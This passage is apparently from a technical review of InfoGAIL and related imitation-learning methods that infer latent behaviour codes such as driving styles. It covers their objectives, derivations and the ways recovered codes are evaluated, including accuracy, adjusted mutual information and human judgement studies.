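The derivation above used $Q(c\mid\tau)$, which takes the whole drive as input, whereas the algorithm uses $Q(c\mid s,a)$, which takes a single frame and action. Li and colleagues made this change because processing entire sequences of images would have required too much computation. If the result is averaged over frames, it is still a lower bound on the information in the drive, since a randomly chosen frame cannot contain more information than the drive it comes from, but the bound can be very loose.

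A cautious driver might brake in 60 per cent of frames and a bold one in 40 per cent. A single frame then gives only 0.03 bits of information about which of them is driving. If the frames were independent, counting the braking frames in a 100-frame drive would identify the driver about 98 per cent of the time. A *Q* that reads single frames therefore gives almost no reward for a style made up of small, steady habits.

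It also rewards the policy for exaggerating the difference between codes. If the car brakes in every frame under one code and in none under the other, a single frame reveals the whole bit, and the car still brakes in 50 per cent of frames on average across the two codes. The discriminator penalises this only if the car reaches speeds that no expert drove at. If *Q* read whole drives, a mild difference in braking would already reveal most of the bit, so exaggerating it would gain much less.

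*Q* can take whole trajectories as input when the data is smaller than video. *Understanding Human Behaviors in Crowds by Imitating the Decision-Making Process* (2018) uses recurrent networks that process a person's complete path, both to judge whether it is real and to infer the code. This means the discriminator can also detect mixing. However, it scores the path as a whole, so the policy gets less information about which step earned the score.

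InfoGAIL also assumes that the prior $p(c)$ is known, so the user must choose the number of codes and how often each occurs. Li and colleagues used two equally likely codes in their driving tests. Suppose instead that people pass on the left 80 per cent of the time, and that this is the only choice being modelled. With two equally likely codes, the policy can match the experts by passing on the left every time under code 1 and 60 per cent of the time under code 2, but the code then carries only 0.16 nats of information about the side. The policy can also use one code for each side, which means passing on the left half the time. This worsens the GAIL part of the objective by 0.10 nats but adds 0.53 nats of information. At $\lambda_1=1$, separating the sides therefore gives a better objective value than matching how often the experts choose each one.

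*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) points out that the assumption of a fixed code does not suit behaviour whose latent state changes during the task.

Li and colleagues also changed the discriminator to use the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives a learner little guidance when its behaviour doesn't overlap with the expert's. If the expert always steers 1, a policy that always steers 0 and one that always steers 0.9 both have the maximum divergence of $\ln2$, although the second is nearly right. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second.

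This replaces the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unrestricted score rather than a probability. The score must not change too steeply between similar inputs, or the difference in scores would no longer measure distance. To enforce this, the algorithm clips every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update.

Clipping forces InfoGAIL to use separate networks for the critic and *Q*, because clipped weights would prevent *Q* from learning anything complex. In InfoGAN, the discriminator and *Q* share all their layers except the last few, so *Q* adds almost no computation. The critic's scores also have no natural unit, so a given value of $\lambda_1$ no longer has a fixed meaning relative to the imitation term. The critic still scores one state-action pair at a time, so the change does not address mixing.

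A Wasserstein distance also depends on how one measures the distance between two states. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compute the Wasserstein distance in a learned space that reflects how states lead to one another, and report expert-level performance from one or a few demonstrations without recorded actions. "Latent" in their title refers to this space, not to a code for different demonstrators. Hausman and colleagues considered a Wasserstein distance, but found that adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs helped most, and they reduced the noise as the policy improved. They also note that if the inference network's loss is high or rising, the policy has probably collapsed to one mode. One can then weaken the discriminator's influence by raising the weight on the code's reward or adding more noise.

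The last addition, reward augmentation, brings in goals that are not in the demonstrations. Li and colleagues add a term $\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s)]$, the expected total of a hand-written reward for the states the policy visits. With this term and the critic, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[D(s,a)]-\lambda_0\,\eta(\pi)-\lambda_1L(\pi,Q)-\lambda_2H(\pi)$$

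For the overtaking task, the car receives a constant reward at each time step. Collisions and leaving the road end the drive, so this reward encourages the car to avoid both. It also offsets a side effect of the code's reward, $\log Q$, which is never positive and so by itself would penalize longer drives.

Li and colleagues argue for reward augmentation because a pure imitator can't be better than its expert, and because it is often easy to state a constraint even when a full reward is hard to write. This is reasonable if the goal is a car that stays on the road, but it makes it harder to tell what the recordings contain, because good driving may now come from the added reward instead of the demonstrations.

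Two further changes make training faster and steadier. The policy starts from behavioural cloning, so it can already drive roughly, but it does not yet drive differently for different codes because the recordings have no code labels. The discriminator and *Q* also train on stored drives from earlier rounds, which makes their updates less noisy. Each stored drive keeps the code that an earlier version of the policy used to produce it, so *Q* may lag behind what the codes currently mean.

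### The same reward from inverse reinforcement learning

Hausman and colleagues reach the reward for recognisable codes by a different route. They begin with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the maximum-entropy version deals with this by preferring policies that are as random as the reward allows:

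$$\min_R\Big(\max_\pi\;H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[R(s,a)]$$

The inner step finds the best policy for a reward *R*, and the outer step looks for the reward under which that policy has the smallest advantage over the expert. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from this problem by adding a suitable penalty on the reward function.

For demonstrations of several skills, Hausman and colleagues let the reward depend on the code as well and replace the entropy $H(\pi)$ with a difference:

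$$H(a\mid s)-H(a\mid s,c)$$

An observer should be able to predict the policy's actions if they know the code, but not otherwise. If the code determines which side the policy chooses when pulling out, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty without the code and none with it, a difference of 1 bit. If the policy ignores the code and chooses either side with equal probability, the uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, so the difference is zero.

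Bayes' rule connects this difference to the inference network. They write

$$\pi(a\mid s,c)=p(c\mid s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(c)}$$

Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over codes and drives gives

$$H(a\mid s,c)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c\mid s,a)\big]+H(a\mid s)-H(c)$$

With a weight $\lambda_H$ on the entropy without the code and $\lambda_I$ on the entropy with it, the two terms become

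$$(\lambda_H-\lambda_I)\,H(a\mid s)+\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c\mid s,a)\big]+\lambda_I H(c)$$

The last part is constant. A neural network approximates the unknown $p(c\mid s,a)$, which makes the middle part the same as InfoGAIL's reward, $\lambda_1\log Q(c\mid s,a)$. Hausman and colleagues also derive this term from InfoGAN's bound. The weight on the entropy term is the difference between $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_I$. If $\lambda_I$ is larger, the formula penalises variety in the policy as a whole, which is the opposite of the original aim.

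The step that uses Bayes' rule is approximate because it uses $p(c)$ as the denominator instead of $p(c\mid s)$, the probability of the code given the current state. The two are equal if the policy draws a new code at every step, as in Hausman and colleagues' notation, but not if the code stays fixed for a whole drive. In that case, once the car is out on the left, the state alone reveals the code, and the action adds no further information about it.

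The exact version would reward $\log p(c\mid s,a)-\log p(c\mid s)$, which is close to zero both before the driver has to choose and after the choice is obvious from the state. The version that both methods use gives about −0.69 in every frame where two codes are equally likely and about 0 once the code is obvious. A policy can therefore increase its reward by drifting to the side of the road that matches its code well before there is a car to overtake, and only the discriminator penalizes this.

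## How are recovered codes tested, and what did the first experiments find?

InfoGAIL's training makes different codes produce different behaviour but doesn't determine what the difference will be, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each code does. They do this in four main ways: they compare the codes with existing labels, change the code and watch the policy, check whether the code helps with prediction or control, or ask people for their judgement. A code can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a code that separates fast drives from slow ones could reliably change the policy's behaviour but match labels for which side the driver passed on no better than chance.

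### Agreement with known labels

Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on two sets of recordings of a person driving in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The first, "pass", is the set of overtaking recordings. In the second, "turn", the driver takes a bend in the inside or outside lane. Each set has 80 trajectories of 100 frames. Li and colleagues compared the code that the inference network *Q* assigned to each human state-action pair with the side on which the driver overtook or the lane the driver used.

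Since the code values have no names, a comparison first has to match them to the labels. The usual rule is to keep the one-to-one renaming that gives the best score:

$$\text{accuracy}=\max_{\sigma}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\sigma(c_n)=y_n\big]$$

Here $c_n$ is the inferred code for item *n*, $y_n$ is its label, $\sigma$ is a renaming of the codes, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With two codes and two labels, the result can't fall below 50 per cent, because swapping the names turns 30 per cent agreement into 70 per cent. Choosing the better naming also inflates the score of a useless code when there are few items. If coin tosses split ten recordings into two groups, the better naming would agree with 62 per cent of the labels on average.

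The table gives the accuracies on "pass". K-means groups similar inputs, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the inputs vary most. The support vector machine (SVM) and the convolutional neural network (CNN) are classifiers trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Trained on labels? | Accuracy (%) | Information about the side (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 50 | 0 |
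| K-means | No | 55.4 | 0.01 |
| PCA | No | 61.7 | 0.04 |
| InfoGAIL | No | 81.9 | 0.32 |
| SVM | Yes | 85.8 | 0.41 |
| CNN | Yes | 90.8 | 0.56 |

The last column is a conversion from the accuracies. It assumes that the two sides are equally common and that both kinds of error are equally frequent. At an accuracy *q*, the information is then

$$I=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

For $q=0.82$ this gives $1-0.235-0.445=0.32$, so an accuracy of 82 per cent supplies only about a third of the 1 bit available. If all the errors fell in one of the two classes, the figure would be 0.43 bits, the most this accuracy allows.

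InfoGAIL clearly beat the other two methods that had no labels. K-means groups frames by overall similarity, and two frames can look alike for reasons unrelated to the side of passing, such as showing the same stretch of track. InfoGAIL's code has to affect what the car does, which may explain its advantage. InfoGAIL also came within four points of the SVM, although the CNN extracted about 1.75 times as much information as InfoGAIL did.

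These scores count state-action pairs, so they don't show when the errors happen. Suppose *Q* guesses at random for the first 36 frames of each drive, before the driver has shown any intention, and makes no mistakes once the car has moved over. Its accuracy is 82 per cent. A *Q* that is right 82 per cent of the time in every frame has the same score but is much more useful, because it anticipates the driver. Scoring only the frames before the car pulls out would test Li and colleagues' claim that their model can anticipate human actions.

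We also can't work out the accuracy for whole drives. A majority vote over 100 frames would get nearly every drive right if the errors are scattered, but if they are concentrated in particular drives, about 18 per cent of drives would have the wrong code however the frames were counted. On "turn", *Q* matched almost all the pairs, though Li and colleagues give no figure. This may be the easier case, since a car's position in the bend shows which lane it is in.

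The data also suited the method. Li and colleagues chose both sets because they contain two distinct modes, and they gave InfoGAIL a code with two equally likely values. The results show that InfoGAIL can find a split that researchers already know exists. Ordinary driving varies in dozens of ways at once, so the same code might capture speed, or a difference nobody had thought to label.

Accuracy is a poor guide when the modes are unequal or the number of codes differs from the number of labels. If 90 per cent of drivers pass on the left, giving every drive the same code is 90 per cent accurate and carries no information. And if several codes may share a label, giving each drive a code of its own is 100 per cent accurate. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, proposed adjusted mutual information (AMI), which subtracts the agreement that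 one would expect by chance:

$$\text{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U,V)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\sqrt{H(U)\,H(V)}-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

*U* is the grouping by label, *V* is the grouping by code, and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information when the groups keep their sizes but their members are random. If $a_i$ of the *N* items have label *i* and $b_j$ have code *j*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[I]=\sum_{i,j}\sum_{n}\frac{n}{N}\log\frac{Nn}{a_ib_j}\cdot\frac{\binom{a_i}{n}\binom{N-a_i}{b_j-n}}{\binom{N}{b_j}}$$

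The last fraction is the probability that a random shuffle puts exactly *n* items with label *i* into group *j*. An AMI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance.

Suppose there are ten drives, five on each side, and a code splits them into two groups of five, with one drive from each side in the wrong group. Its accuracy is 80 per cent. The mutual information is 0.278 bits, but random groupings of the same sizes average 0.086 bits, so the AMI is $(0.278-0.086)/(1-0.086)=0.21$. For the code that gives every drive its own value, shuffling doesn't change the mutual information, so the numerator and the AMI are both zero.

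Vinh and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 random groupings for each number of groups. Without it, the average score rose with the number of groups, so a random split into seven tended to score higher than a random split into three. AMI stayed close to zero for every number of groups. The bias is worst when each group has only a few items, as it would with 20 robot demonstrations and five codes. Replacing the square root in the formula with the larger of the two entropies or with their average can change the score, so a paper should state which version it uses.

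The shuffle treats frames from the same drive as independent, though they are not. With 8,000 independent frames, the correction would be negligible, and InfoGAIL's 0.32 bits would give an AMI of about 0.32. But if a code varies only from drive to drive, the effective sample is 80 drives. Codes assigned by coin toss would then reach 54 per cent accuracy under the better of the two namings, barely below the 55.4 per cent for K-means.

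A code can also match the labels for the wrong reason. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) assembled 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 vehicle models, and tested how well a model can use a few minutes of driving to recognise a driver it was not trained on. People tend to drive the same cars on the same roads, so a model may recognise the car or the road instead of the driver. Models that used only video did about as well as those based on the car's motion, but the video models relied heavily on the route.

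Wang and colleagues therefore added a test with 14,868 pairs of one-minute samples, matched on vehicle model, driving situation, speed and, where it applied, the gap to the car ahead. The model has to decide whether both samples came from the same driver. Hand-designed summaries of the driving performed close to chance on these pairs, while learned representations still carried information about the driver. The same problem could affect "pass". If the driver passed on the left mostly on one stretch of track, a code that reflected the scenery would score well. Comparing left-hand and right-hand passes at the same place would rule this out.

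### Changing the code

A more direct test, which needs no labels, is to run the policy several times from the same starting situation and change only the code. If the behaviour changes by more than the policy's own randomness can explain, the code must be responsible.

Li and colleagues first did this on a flat plane, where an agent moves at constant speed and chooses its direction at each step. It observes its current position and the previous four. Three artificial experts each drew a different kind of circle, with some randomness, and the recordings were not labelled by expert. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL all received a code with three equally likely values, but only InfoGAIL rewarded the policy for making the code recognisable from its behaviour. The cloned policy drifted away from the circles. GAIL produced circular paths that did not separate by code value, while InfoGAIL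 produced one kind of circle for each value. These results are shown in a plot, without a score, and the number of code values was again set in advance to match the number of experts.

In the driving tests, both codes at first produced similar paths and frequent crashes. The paths moved apart during training, and by the end the code determined which side or lane the car took, with a few exceptions. On "turn", Li and colleagues also tried a code that mixed the two values equally, which never occurred in training, and took the resulting paths as a sign that the policy can generalise to some extent. An in-between code makes sense in a bend, where there is room between the lanes, but less so when another car is in the middle.

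Hausman and colleagues used the same kind of test to measure the effect of the code's reward on Walker-2D, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained three expert policies by reinforcement learning, to run forwards, run backwards and jump, and gave the imitator unlabelled state-action pairs from all three. With the code's reward, each code value produced a different one of these behaviours, at about the experts' level. When they trained without this reward, which amounts to plain GAIL with an extra input, all three values produced jumping.

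They repeated the experiment on Humanoid, a simulated body with 17 degrees of freedom, with experts that ran forwards, ran backwards or balanced upright. With the code's reward, the policy ran forwards and balanced almost as well as the experts, but its backward running was suboptimal. Without that reward, the policy balanced whatever the code's value.

This is mode collapse, which GAIL's objective alone does not explain. If the three behaviours are equally common and visit different states, a policy that keeps only one has a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrations of about 0.32 nats, while a policy that used its code to cover all three could reach zero. Training apparently settled on one behaviour, an outcome that the code's reward discourages.

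The experts in these experiments were trained policies rather than people, and their behaviours were different tasks. The direction of movement alone distinguishes forward from backward running, so a single state-action pair may be enough for *Q* to infer the code. The behaviour of two people who do the same task with different habits overlaps far more. The experiments are good evidence that the code's reward can prevent collapse when the modes are far apart, but they don't show how well it works for differences in human style.

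Changing the code is also a somewhat circular test, because training rewards the policy for behaving differently under different codes. A difference in behaviour is therefore partly a sign that the optimisation worked, and the demonstrations may not contain that difference. When Hausman and colleagues gave a reaching arm two codes for a single target, it learned two routes, although the expert had reached the target in one consistent way. Checking whether a code corresponds to something in the demonstrations requires comparing each code's runs with particular groups of recordings.

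*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much driving behaviour changes across style settings, though the researchers supplied the styles. Its "style span" is the difference between the highest and lowest assertiveness scores across those settings. The span was 3.2 when the system generated paths by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a path, and 0.8 when it used a discrete codebook. Most of the gap came from the more assertive styles, while the smoother ones stayed close to the human reference with both methods. A large span can therefore come from one extreme setting, even if the others differ little.

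Behaviour may also change without matching the intended style. *PersonaDrive* (2026) describes a system that retrieves driving examples from a separate database for each style. Its test of style keeps the trained network fixed and switches only the database, so any difference must come from the database. The overall driving score varied by no more than 2.4 per cent between the three styles, which is a useful check that changing the style does not damage the driving. But in one of the comparisons reported there, speed rose by only 6.2 per cent from the conservative to the aggressive setting and acceleration showed no clear order, so somebody who measured only speed might conclude that the setting worked.

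*Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency* (2019) examines when we can be certain that a policy is "calibrated" to a style, such as moving slowly, approaching the basket, or doing both at once. When researchers can state a style as a measurable rule, a short program can check every run and count how often it matches the requested style. Recovered codes are harder to test this way because someone first has to guess the rule.

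### Prediction and control

If a code captures how somebody drives, knowing it should make that person's next action easier to predict. On recordings that training did not use, one can measure the average gain in bits per action:

$$G=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log_2\pi(a_n\mid s_n,c)-\log_2\pi_0(a_n\mid s_n)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is a policy of the same design without a code. (For continuous actions, probability densities replace the probabilities.) The code has to come from an earlier part of the recording. InfoGAIL's *Q* takes the action itself as input, so using its output to predict that same action would be circular. The average can also make an important code look trivial. If the code supplies 1 bit at the moment when the driver chooses a side and nothing afterwards, the gain over a 100-frame drive is only 0.01 bits per frame.

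*DriveDNA* includes a test of this kind. From five seconds of driving, a model predicts the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path over the next one, three and five seconds. Wang and colleagues also give some models samples of the same person's driving, and compare each with a model of the same architecture that doesn't receive them, so network design cannot explain the gain. The samples come with the driver's identity, but one could replace them with a recovered code and measure how much of the gain remains.

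*StyleDrive* (2025) found that models given an annotated driving style produced paths closer to the human driver's than models without it, and took the consistent gains as strong evidence that the annotations are valid. The gains are at least evidence that the labels carry information about the path. But if a label describes the same stretch of driving that the model has to predict, some gain is inevitable, because the label already contains information about the correct path.

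For control, InfoGAIL's headline result is about something else. Li and colleagues report that their policy drove farther before a collision than the human did, with an average distance of 1226.68 against 1203.51. These runs used no latent code at all, although the table in their paper calls the policy InfoGAIL. They also used different recordings, 20 drives of 500 frames each, in which the driver tried to go as fast as possible without a collision. The purpose was to test the changes to GAIL's optimisation by removing them one at a time:

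| Policy | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 701.83 |
| GAIL | 914.45 |
| Full method without stored drives | 1031.13 |
| Full method without the added reward | 1123.89 |
| Full method without the Wasserstein objective | 1177.72 |
| Full method | 1226.68 |
| Human | 1203.51 |

Storing earlier drives mattered most. With the added reward, which here encouraged the car to go faster, the policy beat the human by 1.9 per cent, but it fell 6.6 per cent short without it. These figures do not measure whether a latent code makes a policy drive better.

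On "pass", where the policy had a code, the distance rose steadily during training, but Li and colleagues give no matching curve for a policy without one. The Walker-2D and Humanoid runs are better evidence that the code controls the policy's behavior, because Hausman and colleagues could use the reward from each expert's task to score every code value. Recordings of people seldom come with such a reward.

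### Judgement by people

Li and colleagues call their method interpretable, but they matched the codes to "left", "right", "inside" and "outside" themselves, in data where they already knew the answer. This does not show whether the codes would mean anything to other people. A non-exhaustive literature search found no study in which people judge or name the behaviour codes that InfoGAIL or a similar method recovers.

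*Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest check, although it infers hidden driving styles without training an imitator. One hundred people drove the same model of car over the same roads in Changchun, China. Each driver filled in a questionnaire about their driving, and an expert in the passenger seat scored their style. The latent model divides each drive into ten-second fragments and describes each one by its sideways motion, acceleration and speed. It then treats every driver as a mixture of three hidden styles, with shares $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$.

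Zhang and colleagues named the styles calm, normal and aggressive after looking at the average speeds and accelerations. They gave each driver the score $\theta_1+2\theta_2+3\theta_3$, divided the scores into five levels of aggressiveness, and compared the levels with the human ratings. They report 93 per cent accuracy on urban roads and 94 per cent on highways.

However, these figures count a miss by one level as 0.8 of a success. Of the 30 urban drivers whom people rated at level 3, the model put 17 at level 3, eight at level 4 and five at level 2. That is 57 per cent exact agreement, but partial credit raises it to the reported 91 per cent. A model that put everybody at level 3 would earn at least 0.8 for every driver whom people had rated 2, 3 or 4. The researchers also chose the number of styles. Their entropy measure pointed to six or more, but some of the extra styles had no clear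 character, and three is the customary number. The study supports a rough ordering of drivers from calm to aggressive, but it is much weaker evidence that three styles exist, or that other people would give them the same names.

In most other studies with human judges, people rate the behaviour itself, not the meaning of a recovered code. In *From Words to Wheels* (2024), ten licensed drivers compared driving generated from a verbal command with that of a standard car-following model, and judged the generated driving the better match in 72 per cent of 1,000 events. But the system had received the style in words, so there was no hidden code to interpret. In *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), 116 people compared videos of robot hand movements and generally found those trained with an imitation reward more natural,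 but a movement can look natural whether or not its code means anything.

*The Imitator Game* (2026) has people compare a robot's attempt directly with the demonstration, and also measures automatically whether the robot reached its goals. The judges don't know the episode's difficulty level, so it can't influence their ratings. A study of behaviour codes would similarly need to hide the codes from judges, since judges who know that two clips have different codes will probably look for a difference and find one.

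Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, test people's understanding of a model through a task instead of asking for their opinion. A person sees two outputs of a generative model and adjusts the first one's code until its output is close enough to the second. People should do this faster and more reliably if they understand what each part of the code controls. On synthetic data, the task distinguished models with meaningful codes from models with tangled ones more reliably than simpler tasks did, such as guessing the value of one hidden part. Ross and colleagues used images and artificial time series, but the method would also work for driving. A person would watch a target drive, choose a code, and see the policy drive from the same starting point. With only two codes, they could try both, so the task is informative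 only with many codes or continuous ones.

*PECAN* (2024) ran a similar test with robot motion. Fourteen people searched a learned space of styles for settings that would produce target motions, such as a certain way of placing a cup. The researchers counted how often each person previewed a style in simulation before running it on the real robot, since many previews suggest that the right setting was hard to find. This measures whether people can use a code, which they might learn to do by trial and error without being able to describe it. To test whether people can also describe the codes, one group could write down what each code does, and a second group could try to pick the right code from the descriptions alone.

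## How can the code be inferred from a particular demonstration?

Traffic simulations often start from recordings of real roads. The simulator plays back a driver's recorded actions for a few seconds, then hands the car to the learned policy. InfoGAIL draws the policy's code at random, so with four equally common styles and one code for each, the policy would continue in the driver's own style only a quarter of the time. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) describes this as a limit on InfoGAIL's use with recorded traffic. The inference network *Q* could guess the code from the driver's actions, but it trains only on the policy's own drives, not on human ones.

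### Taking over from a driver

*Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2017) introduces Burn-InfoGAIL, which infers the code from a demonstration during training. Each round begins with a stretch of expert driving, the "burn-in". *Q* predicts a code for every state-action pair in this stretch, and the most frequent prediction becomes the policy's code. The policy then drives with that code, starting from the last state of the burn-in. *Q* is then trained to recover the same code from the policy's driving, while a critic compares this driving with the experts', as in InfoGAIL.

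With the signs used for InfoGAIL, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[D(s,a)]+C(\pi,Q)-\lambda H(\bar Q)$$

where $C=-\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid s,a)]$ is the error *Q* makes in recovering the code and $\bar Q(c)$ is the average of $Q(c\mid\tau)$ over all burn-ins. (Some signs in the paper's printed formula contradict its text, which describes the terms as above.) The last term is large when the experts' burn-ins are spread evenly over the codes. InfoGAIL didn't need it, because its codes came from a fixed distribution whose entropy no network could change. The term also means that the recordings now influence *Q* directly.

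Kuefler and Kochenderfer used simulated cars as the experts in their test. Two standard traffic models, one for acceleration and one for lane changes, controlled the cars on an oval racetrack, with four groups of settings. Aggressive drivers go fast and follow closely, speeders go fast but leave large gaps, tailgaters go slowly and follow closely, and passive drivers go slowly and leave large gaps. Each car's preferred speed also varies at random within its type. The researchers used 960 demonstrations for training and 480 for validation, each five seconds long.

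### Codes that are predictable but empty

Kuefler and Kochenderfer also trained the model without the entropy term ($\lambda=0$). *Q* learned to recover the policy's code with perfect accuracy, but it gave every burn-in the same code, so the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the codes and the true driver types was 0.

This happens because *Q* both assigns the code and predicts it. If *Q* always assigns code 3, it can always predict code 3, and the error *C* falls to zero whatever the policy does. The information in the code, $H(\bar Q)-C$, is then zero because both terms are zero. With $\lambda=500$, *Q* used the codes evenly throughout training, and accuracy and AMI both rose.

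A fixed code distribution rules out this failure, but even with the entropy term, high accuracy for *Q* shows only that the policy's behaviour reveals its code, not that the code is meaningful. Suppose there are two codes, and *Q* assigns one to cars in the inner lane and the other to cars in the outer lane. If the policy stays in the lane that matches its code, *Q* can recover the code from any frame. Both codes are used equally, so the code carries its full 1 bit of information about the policy's behaviour. But if all four driver types use both lanes equally, the AMI between code and driver type is still 0.

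The burn-in narrows the possibilities somewhat because *Q* has to infer the same code before and after the handover. This favours traits that persist, such as speed and following distance, but also lane, which is undesirable.

On the validation set, Burn-InfoGAIL recovered more of the driver types than the other methods trained without labels. One comparison method is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a demonstration into a short code that it can use to reproduce the actions.

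| Method | Trained on labels? | AMI | Equivalent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 0.0 | 25 |
| InfoGAIL | No | 0.16 | 56 |
| VAE, then K-means | No | 0.24 | 64 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | No | 0.38 | 74 |
| VAE, then SVM | Yes | 0.22 | 62 |
| SVM | Yes | 0.95 | 99 |

The last column is a conversion. It assumes equally common types and errors spread evenly over the three wrong answers, so that an accuracy *q* gives

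$$I=2+q\log_2q+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{3}$$

bits out of a possible 2. The AMI is then about half of *I*, because the correction for chance is tiny in a sample of this size.

The SVM's score shows that five seconds of driving contain nearly all the information needed to identify the type, so Burn-InfoGAIL missed most of that information. A code that separated fast drivers from slow ones perfectly, but guessed at random whether they followed closely, would have scored about 0.5. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer ran the policy with each code in turn, one code produced driving that looked aggressive, another produced passive driving, and the other two mostly fell in between. This looks more like a single scale of assertiveness than the two separate traits that defined the types. The VAE lost even more information, since an SVM trained on its codes with the correct labels reached only 0.22.

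The 0.38 is also slightly inflated, because Kuefler and Kochenderfer scored whichever trained model had the highest AMI. Finding that model requires the true types, which someone with unlabelled recordings wouldn't have.

In the driving test, each policy took over in 1,000 situations and drove for 30 seconds each time. The simulator did not stop after a crash, so the table gives the percentage of time spent in each kind of trouble.

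| Policy | Off the road | In collision | In reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| GAIL | 16.5 | 5.9 | 17.7 |
| VAE | 75.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Burn-InfoGAIL never reversed, but it was off the road more than twice as much as InfoGAIL. It had a clearer advantage in staying close to the expert's speed and position, where it had the lowest error over the longest period. GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds, perhaps because the car's speed at the handover still showed how the driver had been driving, and then drifted towards average behaviour. Burn-InfoGAIL's policy has no memory, so it relies on the code to preserve the style once the current state no longer shows it.

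These results come from artificial drivers of four known types in equal numbers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues later reviewed Burn-InfoGAIL alongside other versions of GAIL that they had trained on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a Los Angeles highway, but their driving-style results are still those from the simulated track.

### Encoding the whole demonstration

The VAE kept the driver's speed nearly as well as Burn-InfoGAIL did, but because it trained without a simulator, its errors compounded and it drove off the road. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel et al., 2017) combined a VAE with GAIL, using the VAE to identify the behaviour and GAIL to make the imitation robust.

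A VAE has two parts. The encoder $q(c\mid\tau)$ turns a demonstration into a distribution over codes, and the decoder $p(\tau\mid c)$ gives the probability of the demonstration under a code drawn from that distribution. Ideally, one would train the model to maximise the probability of the recordings, but this requires summing over every possible code. The VAE maximises a lower bound instead:

$$\log p(\tau)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(c\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(\tau\mid c)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

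The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the demonstration from its code. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution over codes for differing from the prior $p(c)$, which is usually a standard Gaussian. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior, so a better encoder gives a tighter bound. InfoGAIL's bound uses the same fact, but a VAE's encoder is trained on the recorded demonstrations.

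A code is worth using only if it raises the log-probability of the demonstrations by more than the penalty for using it. Averaged over the demonstrations, this penalty is at least the mutual information between the code and the demonstration, so it is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats for a code that distinguishes left from right in an even split. Suppose the decoder for the experts who steer −1 or +1 outputs a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a code, its best prediction is 0, and knowing the side raises the log-probability of a single action by about 50 nats, far more than the penalty. A decoder that could put a peak on each side would gain only 0.69 nats from the code, which the penalty would cancel, so it would do just as well without the code.

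In Wang and colleagues' model, the encoder is a recurrent network that processes the states of a whole demonstration forwards and backwards. It averages the results and produces the mean and spread of a Gaussian, from which the model draws a code of 20 or 30 numbers. One decoder is a policy $\pi(a\mid s,c)$, and a second predicts the next state. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,c)+\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,c)\Big]+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c\mid s_{1:T})\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

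where $s_{1:T}$ are the states of the demonstration.

The GAIL stage then repeatedly picks a demonstration, encodes it, runs the policy with the resulting code, and trains a discriminator $D(s,a\mid c)$ that also takes the code as input. The discriminator therefore compares the policy's run with the demonstration that the code came from. Triple-GAIL needed labels for this, but here the encoder produces the code.

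If the encoder is exact and the discriminator is the best possible, the policy minimises the average

$$\int p(c)\,\text{JS}\big(p(\cdot\mid c),\,G(\cdot\mid c)\big)\,dc$$

up to constants, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $p(\cdot\mid c)$ describes the demonstrations with code *c* and $G(\cdot\mid c)$ what the policy does with it. Plain GAIL averages over the modes before comparing, whereas this method compares within each code and averages afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that if the code removes most of the ambiguity, each comparison involves roughly one mode, so there is little left to collapse.

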